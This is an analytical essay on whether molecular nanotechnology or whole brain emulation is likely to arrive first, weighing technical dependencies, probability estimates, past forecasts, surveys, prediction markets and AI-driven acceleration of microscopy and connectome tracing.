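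Eugene Leitl, who later attended the Oxford workshop on WBE, offered one four days after Sandberg's message. He proposed starting with the nematode worm, which is small enough to freeze so fast that its water turns to glass instead of forming ice crystals. An atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip, or an electron microscope would image the frozen tissue. A vacuum, a laser or an ion beam would then strip away a thin layer, and the cycle would repeat. Software would clean up the images and trace the outlines. Leitl thought the rest was "just a lot of drudgery, and some serious money", plus perhaps a few advances in microscopes and computers.

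He was largely right about scanning, since the team that mapped the male fly used much the same cycle, though on chemically fixed tissue. He was less right about the drudgery. He imagined a "Cyberworm" project that would succeed before 2030 by combining frozen sections, stains, voltage-sensitive dyes, mutant worms and the worm's genome. With four years left, no one has emulated a worm, and the main obstacle is working out how its neurons behave.

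In December 1998 the programmer Hal Finney also doubted that uploading needed advanced nanotechnology, writing that "there are other paths than super nanotech". He suggested high-resolution magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), or freezing a brain, slicing it, scanning the slices and using software to undo the freezing damage in the model. He expected uploads to need much more computing power than anyone then had. Slicing has worked much better than MRI. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a scan would need a resolution of five nanometres, and the MRI microscopes in their survey resolve about three microns, which is 600 times coarser.

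### Probes inside living brains

Some researchers still defend a version of Sandberg's claim about neuroscience. In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) named tiny probes that collect data inside living brains as one of the two biggest uncertainties about WBE. Daniel Eth, then an applied physicist at Yale, went further in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), claiming that WBE is unlikely without such probes. His argument starts from evidence that much of the brain's processing happens inside cells. Neurons compute in their branches and fibres, synapses do more than pass signals along, and cells also affect each other through electric fields and drifting chemicals. Most of this surprised neuroscientists, so Eth expects more surprises.

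Eth argues that researchers will have to watch these processes at the scale of nanometres and in living brains, because a system this complicated may behave differently in a dish. Electron microscopes work only on dead tissue, MRI is too coarse, and electrodes on single cells can follow only a few signals in a few neurons. That leaves nanoscale probes as the only foreseeable tool. In Sandberg and Bostrom's alternative, researchers alternate large scans with laboratory experiments and refine the model each time, but Eth was "very doubtful" that this would provide enough detail.

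The weak step in this argument is the assumption that studying small processes requires small devices. Biologists routinely study molecules with instruments far bigger than molecules. The glowing sensors that neuroscientists use in mice are single proteins a few nanometres across. Neurons make them from an added gene, and researchers read them with an ordinary microscope. If these count as nanoscale probes, researchers already have some of what Eth says they need. They also don't have to watch every synapse if the rules they learn from smaller samples carry over to human neurons. Nobody knows whether they will, so Eth's doubt is reasonable, but it is far from proof that WBE is impossible without new devices.

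Even if Eth is right about the probes, they might not require MNT. In discussing the paper with readers, he said they might contain ordinary chip circuitry, consist of folded DNA, or be unlike anything that exists. Neither chip factories nor DNA folding uses mechanosynthesis. Making enough probes need not require self-copying machines, either. If each neuron needed one probe ten microns square, a standard 300-millimetre silicon wafer would have room for about 700 million of them, and roughly 120 wafers would supply all 86 billion neurons. Powering the probes and collecting their data would be much harder, as would getting them into place, since many of the brain's capillaries are narrower than ten microns. Ordinary nanofabrication may never make a probe that is small and capable enough, but nobody has shown that it can't.

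Merkle's version does assume MNT. His "neurobots" would sit on or near nerve cells and record the time of each passing impulse on a polymer tape, which would then leave the body. He thinks existing proposals for recording at this scale might be only marginally effective without MNT. He wants the recordings mainly for a test in which researchers would build one emulation from the impulses recorded in life and another from a scan of the same person's preserved brain, then compare the two without running either. The WBE milestone only requires a model to match whatever recordings the testers have, however sparse. Requiring a check as thorough as Merkle's would practically make MNT a prerequisite.

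Merkle describes scanning the brain with an array of very sharp tips spaced 100 nanometres apart. The array maps the exposed surface and stores several copies of the data before removing that layer. Each tip covers a square of 100 by 100 nanometres, which contains a million points at a resolution of 0.1 nanometres. At ten million points a second, scanning the square takes a tenth of a second. If the array descends one nanometre after each scan, it moves about a millimetre a day and finishes a brain 100 millimetres thick in roughly 100 days.

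Merkle notes that the mechanism that moves a tip could be large, as in today's microscopes, or molecular. In an array ten centimetres square, one large mechanism could sweep all trillion tips across the surface, but each tip would still need its own sensor and, on uneven tissue, its own height control. Chip factories can make features small enough for this array, but they can't make a trillion atomically sharp tips that move separately, so this design probably needs something close to MNT. Merkle adds that a much less detailed scan may be enough, and leaves that question to neuroscience.

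### Drawing the dependencies as a graph

A dependency graph makes it easier to see which of these needs are hard. Each capability is a node, with arrows leading to it from its inputs. An "all of these" node is complete only after its slowest input is ready and the pieces have been joined, while an "any of these" node depends only on its fastest input.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* splits WBE into two largely independent problems. Scanning means reading the connections and synapse strengths of a particular brain, and "functionalization" means working out how such parts behave. WBE needs both, so it is an "all of these" node. The table gives a simple graph for both technologies, and an asterisk marks anything that needs MNT or something very close to it.

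| Node | Rule | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| WBE | All of these | A scan, rules for how neurons behave, a computer, tests on animals |
| Scan | Any of these | Electron microscopy, expansion microscopy, molecular disassembly* |
| Rules for neurons | Any of these | Experiments with light and electrodes, probes made from chips or DNA, neurobots* |
| Computer | Any of these | Conventional chips, molecular computers* |
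| MNT | All of these | Reliable chemistry, stiff moving parts, self-copying, a factory |
| Stiff moving parts | Any of these | The direct route, the staged route through biology, perhaps carbon nanotubes |

WBE has a hard dependency on MNT if it cannot happen without the inputs marked with an asterisk. Here it can, because the scan, the rules and the computer each have at least one other input. The dependency would be hard if all the inputs without an asterisk failed at any one of those three nodes. In 1998 Sandberg believed this was true of all three. MNT has no input that requires WBE, so the graph shows no hard dependency in the other direction.

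The inputs can all fail for the same reason. If an emulation has to track the states of individual proteins, electron microscopes will miss most of what matters, conventional computers will be far too slow, and experimenters will struggle to learn the rules. The level of detail a brain model needs is therefore the most important thing to know about the dependency.

### When help can change the order

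Many arguments about the order say that one technology would greatly speed up the other. That can be true without affecting which comes first.

Suppose, using invented dates, that MNT would arrive in 2070 and WBE in 2090 if neither contributed to the other. If MNT then provides neurobots and better computers, WBE might arrive in 2078 instead. The gap shrinks from 20 years to eight, but MNT is still first. If the original dates were swapped, with WBE arriving in 2070 and MNT in 2090, the same tools would arrive 20 years after WBE, too late to speed up its development.

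In general, if one technology starts helping the other only when it arrives, the help can shorten the gap between their arrivals but can't change which comes first. A hard dependency of WBE on MNT is different because WBE couldn't arrive at all without MNT.

The same applies to emulated researchers. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people, which would fit 20 years of thinking into about a week. Hanson also expected emulations to be cheap to copy. A large team of emulated chemists might therefore design an assembler very quickly, although their experiments would still take as long as anyone else's. MNT might then follow WBE by only a few years, but WBE would still have come first, so the prospect of such a team shouldn't change the probability that MNT comes first.

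Precursors to MNT, unlike MNT itself, can help before either technology arrives. Suppose MNT is due in 2070 and WBE in 2075, but chemists on the staged route to MNT develop DNA sensors that save neuroscientists ten years. WBE then arrives in 2065, five years before MNT. So useful early nanotechnology makes WBE more likely to come first, unless the dependency is hard or the early work brings MNT forward by as much. Sandberg's story about uploading in 2030 combines both kinds of help. He credits nanotechnology with the knowledge of neurons as well as the disassembler, but the knowledge might come from simple nanoscale tools, while the disassembler would need something much closer to MNT.

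Whether a system counts as MNT or only as a precursor depends on the milestone. The MNT milestone requires ten products that each weigh at least a gram. If Merkle's trillion tips and their machinery formed a layer of diamond 100 nanometres thick, they would weigh about 3.5 milligrams. Even a layer 100 times thicker would weigh only about a third of a gram. A self-copying system might therefore build the scanner before it met the MNT milestone. MNT would probably still come first, because its developers would only have to scale up, while the brain researchers would have to complete, interpret and test a scan.

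### Putting a probability on the dependency

Let *d* be the probability that WBE has a hard dependency on MNT, and *q* the probability that MNT comes first if it doesn't. Both assume that at least one of the technologies arrives. If the dependency is hard, the first to arrive must be MNT, so that case contributes *d* × 1. The other case contributes (1 − *d*) × *q*. Adding them gives

P(MNT first) = *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*

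For example, a forecaster who sees a 30% chance of a hard dependency (*d* = 0.3) and otherwise thinks either order equally likely (*q* = 0.5) should give MNT a 65% chance of coming first (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65). With the same *d*, she should favour WBE only if *q* is below about 29%.

| | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.1 | 37% | 55% | 73% |
| *d* = 0.3 | 51% | 65% | 79% |
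| *d* = 0.9 | 93% | 95% | 97% |

Sandberg's confidence in 1998 roughly matches the bottom row, where *q* hardly matters. Since then, work on chips and microscopes has made such a high *d* hard to defend. As *d* falls, the answer depends more on how long each path would take by itself.

A forecaster can estimate *d* by judging how likely each of Sandberg's claims is to be true in the hard sense. Suppose the forecaster gives 5% to computing, 20% to knowledge of neurons and 10% to scanning. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 32%. But all three are more likely if emulating the brain requires very fine detail, so they tend to be true together. If the less likely claims held only when the most likely one did, *d* would be 20%. The true value is probably between 20% and 32%.

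She also has to remember that *d* assumes at least one technology arrives. Suppose she starts with a 30% chance of a hard dependency. She thinks at least one technology has a 60% chance of arriving if the dependency is hard, when everything rests on MNT, and an 85% chance if it isn't. Among the futures in which something arrives, the share with a hard dependency is

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.85) ≈ 0.23

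With *q* still at 0.5, the chance that MNT comes first drops from 65% to about 62%.

The easiest mistake is to count the dependency twice. If a forecaster has already given WBE a late date because she expects brain researchers to wait for MNT, a *q* based on her dates includes the dependency, and adding *d* would count it again. To estimate *q*, she should use the dates she would expect if everything marked with an asterisk were removed from the WBE part of the graph.

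## Weighing past forecasts, surveys and rates of progress

To estimate *q*, the chance that MNT comes first if WBE doesn't depend on it, a forecaster needs a rough idea of how long each technology will take to develop. She can make one estimate from her list of open problems, then check it against other people's predictions and each field's rate of progress. Most of this evidence concerns only one of the technologies, so she has to be careful when inferring their order from it.

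### Dates from the 1990s

Yudkowsky gave dates for both technologies long before he wrote about the multiple stage fallacy. Clark (1999), in *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, quotes him as expecting nanotechnology in 2015, AI beyond human ability ("transhuman AI") in 2020 and uploading in 2040, provided nothing disrupted progress. He expected uploading to reach the average person in 2060. Clark thought these dates a little early, but he expected uploading to follow soon if nanotechnology did arrive in 2015. He couldn't see why ordinary people should have to wait another 20 years for it. He also thought nobody could tell whether nanotechnology or AI would come first.

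Drexler also favoured 2015. In a 1993 forecast for WIRED magazine (archived by Elon University), he wrote that miniaturisation trends pointed to molecular-sized devices around that year. With such devices, a million supercomputers of the day could fit in a pocket. When WIRED asked nanotechnologists in 1995 when the first assembler would arrive, Drexler again said 2015, and Richard Smalley, later his main critic, gave the earliest date. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), Bostrom thought that strong nanotechnology might arrive "perhaps even within a few decades" and would make uploading possible.

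Scoring these dates requires a rule for how accurate a forecast must be. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) counts a forecast as a success if the event happens within a set margin on either side of the predicted date. The margin is 30% of the time between the forecast and that date, so Yudkowsky's date for nanotechnology, which was 16 years ahead, gets almost five years either way. If the forecaster gave a range, the event has to fall inside it.

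| Forecast | Date | Window | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1993: devices of molecular size | 2015 | 2008–2021 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanotechnology | 2015 | 2010–2019 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: transhuman AI | 2020 | 2013–2026 | Depends on the definition |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: uploading | 2040 | 2027–2052 | Not yet due |
| Leitl, 1998: worm emulation | By 2030 | 1998–2030 | Not yet due |
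| Sandberg, 1998: the pieces for uploading | 2030 | 2020–2039 | Not yet due |

Bostrom's forecast isn't in the table because "a few decades" could mean 30 years or 60. The last row treats Sandberg's scenario as a prediction, though he offered it only as a story. In the story, research teams have already copied the nervous systems of trained worms into computers by hand by 2030, and a mouse, a monkey and a cryonics patient follow within a few years. Nobody has copied a trained worm's nervous system yet, so little time also remains for Leitl's Cyberworm to arrive on schedule.

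The missed forecasts for nanotechnology got its date wrong, but nobody can check a forecast of the order until either nanotechnology or whole-brain emulation arrives. Yudkowsky predicted nanotechnology for 2015 and emulation for 2040. Nanotechnology is now 11 years late, but his order would still be right if it arrived before 2040 and emulation arrived on time. If emulation were late too, nanotechnology could arrive even later and still come first.

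Correcting only the nanotechnology date would be a mistake. Forecasters in the 1990s mostly gave nanotechnology the earlier date, so its forecasts could be checked sooner. The dates for whole-brain emulation (WBE) have not been tested, and the optimism that made the nanotechnology dates too early may well have affected them too. Someone who postpones nanotechnology to 2060 and leaves WBE at 2040 will expect WBE first simply because its predicted date hasn't passed.

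Yudkowsky probably got the order of nanotechnology and transhuman AI wrong. He predicted that nanotechnology would arrive five years earlier, but as of late 2026 transhuman AI is much closer than an assembler. Clark did better by declining to rank the two.

How far errors of date damage an order depends on whether the errors are shared. If each date has a typical error (standard deviation) of *s* years, and the two errors have correlation *r*, the gap between the dates has a typical error of

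*s* × √(2(1 − *r*))

Suppose a forecaster puts MNT 25 years before WBE and *s* is 20 years. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the gap has a typical error of 28 years, and she gets the order right 81% of the time. If *r* is 0.5, perhaps because a weak economy would delay both technologies, this rises to 89%. But if the errors are independent and *s* is 40 years, she is right only 67% of the time.

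### What people expect now

The most careful recent evidence on WBE comes from Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*. In late 2024 they surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Of these, 33 came from a list of researchers on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The survey asked by which year an emulation of at least one worm, one mouse and one human would exist. Each respondent gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. These are the median answers:

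| Emulation of | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| A mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| A human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The wording is close to the WBE milestone, but the milestone is a little stricter because it requires a match with neural recordings, which Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did not. The human median of 2125 is also imprecise. Respondents chose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 to 2150, so an answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137.

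Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group replied, even with rewards of $75 and $20 respectively. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people with strong views on emulation had no special reason to take part. About a quarter of those who started did not finish, and some who finished described their answers as "wild speculation".

The medians may also obscure disagreement among respondents. On the related question of whether anyone could in theory decode some memories from a well-preserved brain, the median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Respondents gave a median chance of 40% that an emulation could be made from a preserved brain and recordings of other animals of the same species, and 62% if the recordings came from the same animal. Because the neuroscientists disagree this much about what a scan contains, their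 dates for using one can't be very firm.

Forecasters on the public website Metaculus are much more optimistic. In late 2025, the median forecast from 173 people on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, about the date by which the median neuroscientist gives a 10% chance. The site showed a range from 2042 to 2207. The gap may exist partly because forecasters expect AI to come first and speed up brain research. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters gave a 1% chance that emulation would produce human-level digital intelligence before any other method.

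That second question is about the order of WBE and AI, not WBE and nanotechnology. Its standard for emulation is stricter than its title suggests, since Metaculus requires the emulated human to be functioning, lasting and sane. A separate group of 41 forecasters estimated that an hour of the first emulation's experience would cost $7,620 to run. At that price, a working year of 2,000 hours would cost about $15 million, so these forecasters seem to expect the first emulation well before Hanson's affordable one.

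Two markets on Manifold, where people bet play money, have covered WBE. In *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded*, six traders put the chance of an upload at 34% by 2040 and 52% by 2050. In *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, seven traders put it at 38%, assuming that nobody builds another kind of human-level AI first. One commenter who had published on WBE said he had become much more pessimistic about it.

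#### The thinner evidence on MNT

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists, but nobody seems to have done a similar survey of chemists or surface scientists about MNT. The best-known estimate comes from one person, Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant PhD. According to Manifold's *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?*, he gave advanced nanotechnology a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 in the absence of transformative AI.

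That market uses Snodin's definition of a "core" system, in which molecular machines mechanically assemble small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. Traders gave such a system a 14% chance of being developed before 2030. They gave a 13% chance in Manifold's *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?*, which has a far harder test. A "consequential" system must make a range of complex, very high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and each kilogram of machinery must produce a kilogram of product every three days.

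The two prices can't both be sensible. Any consequential system is also a core system, so the prices together imply that if anyone builds a core system before 2030, there is a 93% chance that somebody will also have turned one into a cheap, fast factory by then. The more likely explanation is that about 15 people traded in each market and nobody bothered to correct the prices.

Metaculus' *Will molecular nanotechnology have been proven feasible by the following years?* has the same weakness, with 19 forecasters. It also concerns proof of feasibility rather than arrival, and an experiment might prove MNT feasible decades before anyone built a factory.

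| Question | Forecast | People | Main difference from the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human emulation (Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues) | 50% by 2125 | Up to 312 | No neural tests |
| Human upload (Manifold) | 34% by 2040 | 6 | Must include the person's consciousness |
| Advanced nanotechnology (Snodin) | 1–2% by 2040 | 1 | Assumes no transformative AI |
| MNT "proven feasible" (Metaculus) | 24% by 2030, 56% by 2040, 77% by 2050 | 19 | Feasibility, not arrival |
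| Consequential system (Manifold) | 13% before 2030 | 15 | Price and speed limits |

The forecasts cover such different questions that a reader can get either order by choosing which numbers to compare. On Metaculus, the chance that MNT has been proven feasible passes 50% around 2038, 35 years before the median date for a human emulation, which suggests that MNT is well ahead. But Snodin's estimate of 1–2% for MNT by 2040 is far below the 34% that Manifold's traders gave an upload by the same year, which suggests that WBE is ahead. Neither comparison is worth much. The survey of neuroscientists deserves the most weight, and it implies only that WBE is probably a long way off.

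### How well have long-range forecasts done?

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that we can learn surprisingly little from past forecasting exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to check. For example, it is hard to say what would have fulfilled a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and most had little incentive to be accurate. A good score can also result from picking easy questions.

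A few studies have scored large collections of forecasts anyway. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967 to appear by the end of the century. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but in computers and communication the figure was about 80%. This is mildly encouraging for forecast dates that depend on computing power, but computing power is unlikely to be what delays whole-brain emulation.

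Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They concluded that quantitative methods are best at predicting when something will happen and that experts are best at predicting whether it will, since expert forecasts most often came true eventually. They also found that forecasters were as likely to name a date too late as too early, so the premature dates forecast for nanotechnology don't reflect a general rule that technology arrives later than predicted.

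Mullins, who had worked on that study, then examined 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. Forecasts based on trends again beat expert opinion. Among these forecasts, a longer horizon made no difference to accuracy, perhaps because accuracy had already dropped by the ten-year mark. All the methods beat a model of uninformed guessing, but Muehlhauser found that model unconvincing. The sample also leaves out 43% of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess, because Mullins's team could not verify them, and those may have been harder or easier than the rest.

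Neither Fye and colleagues nor Mullins reports testing whether forecasters put two events in the right order. Mullins's measures cover whether an event happened, how fully, and how far from the predicted date. Two forecasts can both succeed on these measures and still have the order wrong. Suppose someone in 2026 predicts MNT for 2070 and WBE for 2080. With the 30% margin, the MNT forecast succeeds if MNT arrives between 2057 and 2083, and the WBE forecast succeeds if WBE arrives between 2064 and 2096. If WBE came in 2066 and MNT in 2080, both forecasts would count as successes. Researchers could test predicted order by taking pairs of events forecast in the same old document and checking which happened first.

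The psychologist Philip Tetlock came closer to testing a ranking, though in world politics. He collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Doing well on the weapons question requires giving higher probabilities to the countries that go on to acquire them, which is a kind of ranking. Accuracy fell faster on the subjects where expertise had not helped in the short run. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so this is tentative evidence that expert rankings can be useful decades ahead in some fields, and nobody knows whether MNT or WBE is one of them.

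Tetlock and colleagues also describe a check on whether someone's forecasts for different periods fit together. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening each year, its chance of happening within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

so a 1% yearly chance becomes 63% over a century. Applied to the Metaculus figures for MNT, this gives a yearly chance of about 5% in the 2030s and 6% in the 2040s. The figures are consistent, but a nearly constant chance suits an event that could happen at any time, such as a war. If proving MNT feasible takes several steps in series, the yearly chance should start near zero and climb as researchers complete them.

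### Comparing effort and speed

Both fields are tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even including those who do overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software. There seems to be no similar count for MNT. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* says that developing the technology attracts relatively little investment. The largest group to publish results on the direct route is CBN's, whose carbon paper had 47 authors.

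Funding figures for nanotechnology as a whole are much larger than those for molecular nanotechnology (MNT). McCray, a historian, describes US federal funding of almost a billion dollars a year in the 2000s, but that figure is no guide to spending on MNT because it covers nanotechnology research in general.

On these figures, WBE has perhaps ten times as many people as the direct route to MNT. But if we count DNA nanotechnology and protein design towards MNT because they might lead to the staged route, MNT could easily have the larger workforce. We also can't estimate dates from a headcount without knowing how much work remains. If WBE needs ten times as many years of labour as MNT, ten times the staff would only let it finish at the same time. The figures are more useful for showing that MNT's pace is less stable, since one rich backer could double the effort on the direct route within a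 few years, and one company could end most of it by changing its plans.

Forecasts from trends have the better record, so one could extend a trend until it reaches the milestone. The obvious trend to use is the cost of mapping a neuron, which fell from $16,500 in 1986 to about $100 in 2025, halving roughly every 5.3 years. It would have to halve another 13 times before a human brain could be mapped for $1 billion, which at that rate would take until about 2094.

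If Schons is right that a mouse connectome would take five years and $100 million, and work starts at once, the cost would fall to about $1.40 a neuron by 2031, having halved about once a year since 2025. At that pace, the cost of a human connectome would fall to $1 billion in 2038. The two extrapolations of this cost differ by 56 years because one extends the trend of the past four decades and the other extends a plan for the next five years.

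Even a reliable date for the map would not be enough to predict when WBE will arrive. Researchers finished the worm's map 40 years ago and still cannot emulate a worm. The cost per neuron tracks only work that people already know how to do. A first working system also depends on unsolved problems, such as how to reproduce lasting memory, for which there is no cost trend to extrapolate.

MNT has hardly any trends to extend. CBN's yields of 93% and 84% are for different reactions, so they don't show progress over time. Atom counts are even more misleading, because the number fell while the task became far harder. By 1990 researchers at IBM had spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which only rested on the surface. The largest carbon pattern of 2026 has 18 atoms, but they are chemically bonded to the surface.

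Self-copying makes extrapolation harder still. Going from 18 atoms to a gram of carbon takes about 71 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take until 2097. But if machines copied themselves every day, the total could double daily, and 71 doublings would take about ten weeks. A graph of atoms placed might therefore look almost flat until shortly before MNT arrived. Whether the graph is flat or rising is weak evidence of how far away MNT is.

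### Who makes the forecasts

People who think a technology is impossible seldom give a date for it, so published dates come mostly from people who expect it, many of whom also want it. The investor who writes Bayesian Investor thought WBE had perhaps more than a 10% chance of success within a decade. He wrote that he studied it mainly because he wanted to upload his own mind, and he was considering investing in a company that hoped to achieve WBE within five years. He noticed that this schedule matched the usual horizon of venture capital "suspiciously" well.

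The survey of neuroscientists also has authors with a stake in the subject. One of them, Emil Kendziorra, works at the European Biostasis Foundation, and biostasis means preserving people in the hope of reviving them later. But the respondents supplied the dates, and their median, 2125, is later than anyone hoping to be uploaded alive would want.

Sceptics can have motives as well. In 1995 Smalley gave WIRED the earliest date for an assembler, but by 2001 he was arguing that assemblers were impossible. According to the Foresight Institute, he feared that public alarm about nanotechnology would threaten the field's government funding. The institute has long promoted Drexler's ideas, so it is hardly neutral, and Smalley may have changed his mind because he had thought harder about the chemistry. Either way, his reversal is a reason not to rely on one eminent person's date.

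Wishful thinking distorts the predicted order only if it affects one technology more than the other. Someone who hopes to be frozen, repaired by nanomachines and perhaps uploaded has reason to want both, and may predict both too early by similar amounts. Familiarity is a more likely source of bias. In a 1997 essay, Bostrom relied on Drexler's books for the prospects of nanotechnology and referred readers to the Foresight Institute for news of progress. People in those circles had a detailed textbook on nanotechnology but none on uploading, which probably made nanotechnology seem closer.

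The WBE literature draws on a small group of people too. Sandberg wrote the 1998 scenario, co-wrote the 2008 roadmap and advised on the 2025 report. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article for the Allen Institute, Muir (2026) wrote that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function within several years and that human emulation might happen "in our lifetime". The article features Anton Arkhipov, who works at the institute and co-wrote the 2025 report. Treating the article and the report as independent signs of optimism would therefore count some of the same opinions twice.

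If *n* forecasts are equally reliable and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Drexler's two dates of 2015 and Yudkowsky's probably count as little more than one. A forecaster should therefore let the published dates move her *q* by a few percentage points at most. A survey that asked chemists, surface scientists and neuroscientists about both milestones, and then asked which would come first, would justify a larger change.

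## Allowing for AI that speeds up both paths

Dan Clemmensen picked nanotechnology over uploading in 1998, but he made an exception for a superintelligence that might emerge suddenly from the internet of the day, together with "some unpredictable additional factor". He thought it might then complete nanotechnology and use it to upload people so quickly that, to humans, both would seem to arrive at once. A year later, Clark also expected AI and nanotechnology to arrive close together, and wrote that if AI came first, it would be "not by much, the AI would see to that".

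In both scenarios, uploading still follows nanotechnology, if only by days, because both men pictured nanotechnology as the tool for uploading. But if WBE doesn't require MNT, an AI could finish either one first, depending on how much of each path AI can speed up.

### AI as a researcher in late 2026

The clearest measurements of AI's effect on research come from AI research itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI.

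In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times faster. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In METR's original tests, the length of tasks the leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The updated tests include much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. AI does less well on tasks that need judgement.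 METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful.

These figures are a poor guide to chemistry or neuroscience. AI researchers run nearly all their experiments on computers, while MNT and WBE researchers also have to do physical work, such as cooling a microscope or keeping a mouse alive.

### Placing molecules

*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system trained at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to arrange carbon monoxide molecules on copper. A scanning tunnelling microscope images the surface, one program finds the molecules, and another assigns each to a target. The AI then chooses the voltage, current and speed at which the microscope's tip drags a molecule towards its target. A new image shows where the molecule ended up. During training,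 the AI received 100 points for a molecule that landed close enough to its target and less than 10 for one that didn't.

The largest structure contains 37 molecules and took about 900 iterations over 25 hours, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), a release from the US Department of Energy. The release opens by describing more than 25 hours of work without a human operator, but later says that a person sometimes has to repair the tip. Narasimha and colleagues call their method "semi-automated".

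That is about 24 iterations per molecule. A perfect controller might need only one per molecule, which would take about an hour at the same pace, and only a faster microscope would reduce the time further.

Sliding molecules is also much easier than mechanosynthesis, because the molecules change position but keep their bonds. AI has begun to control reactions too. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which deep learning drove reactions at individually chosen bonds in molecules on gold. CBN's inverted microscope might suit automation better than Oak Ridge's microscope, since each tool molecule provides a fresh tip of known structure.

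On the staged route, AI programs now propose chains of amino acids that should fold into a requested shape, and laboratories make the best candidates and test them. This gives engineers many more soft parts to choose from, but it does not yet solve the problem Jones raised with the route, which is how to get from soft parts to stiff machinery.

### Tracing neurons

AI has done far more for WBE so far, and it accounts for much of the fall in the cost of mapping a neuron. Tracing software mostly errs by splitting one neuron into pieces or merging two into one. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) collects 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders about such mistakes in mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. A model trained on these decisions matches human accuracy at correcting splits and identifying merges. On tissue like that in its training data, the model's confidence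 also predicts its accuracy well, so a laboratory could let it decide the cases where it is confident and send the rest to people.

General-purpose AI does much worse without this training. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of fragments from mouse brains to Claude Opus 5 and asked whether each pair belonged to one neuron. It scored 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. Three smaller models scored about 50% on a larger test across all four species, but 94% to 95% after training on the expert decisions. After training only on mouse and fly tissue, these models scored at most 83% for splits and 77% for merges on human tissue.

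Even 95% accuracy is far too low for a human brain. FlyWire's map of a fly brain took about three million corrections, or roughly 22 per neuron. At that rate a human brain would need almost two trillion, and a model that got 5% of them wrong would leave over 90 billion mistakes, about one per neuron.

Other tools save labour in smaller steps. *Probe-EM* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether fragments belong together, which reduced manual proofreading time by a third. In 2026, Google Research cut its tracing system's errors by 4.4% by adding artificial neuron shapes to the training data. The company calculates that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, about 3,400 person-years would remain.

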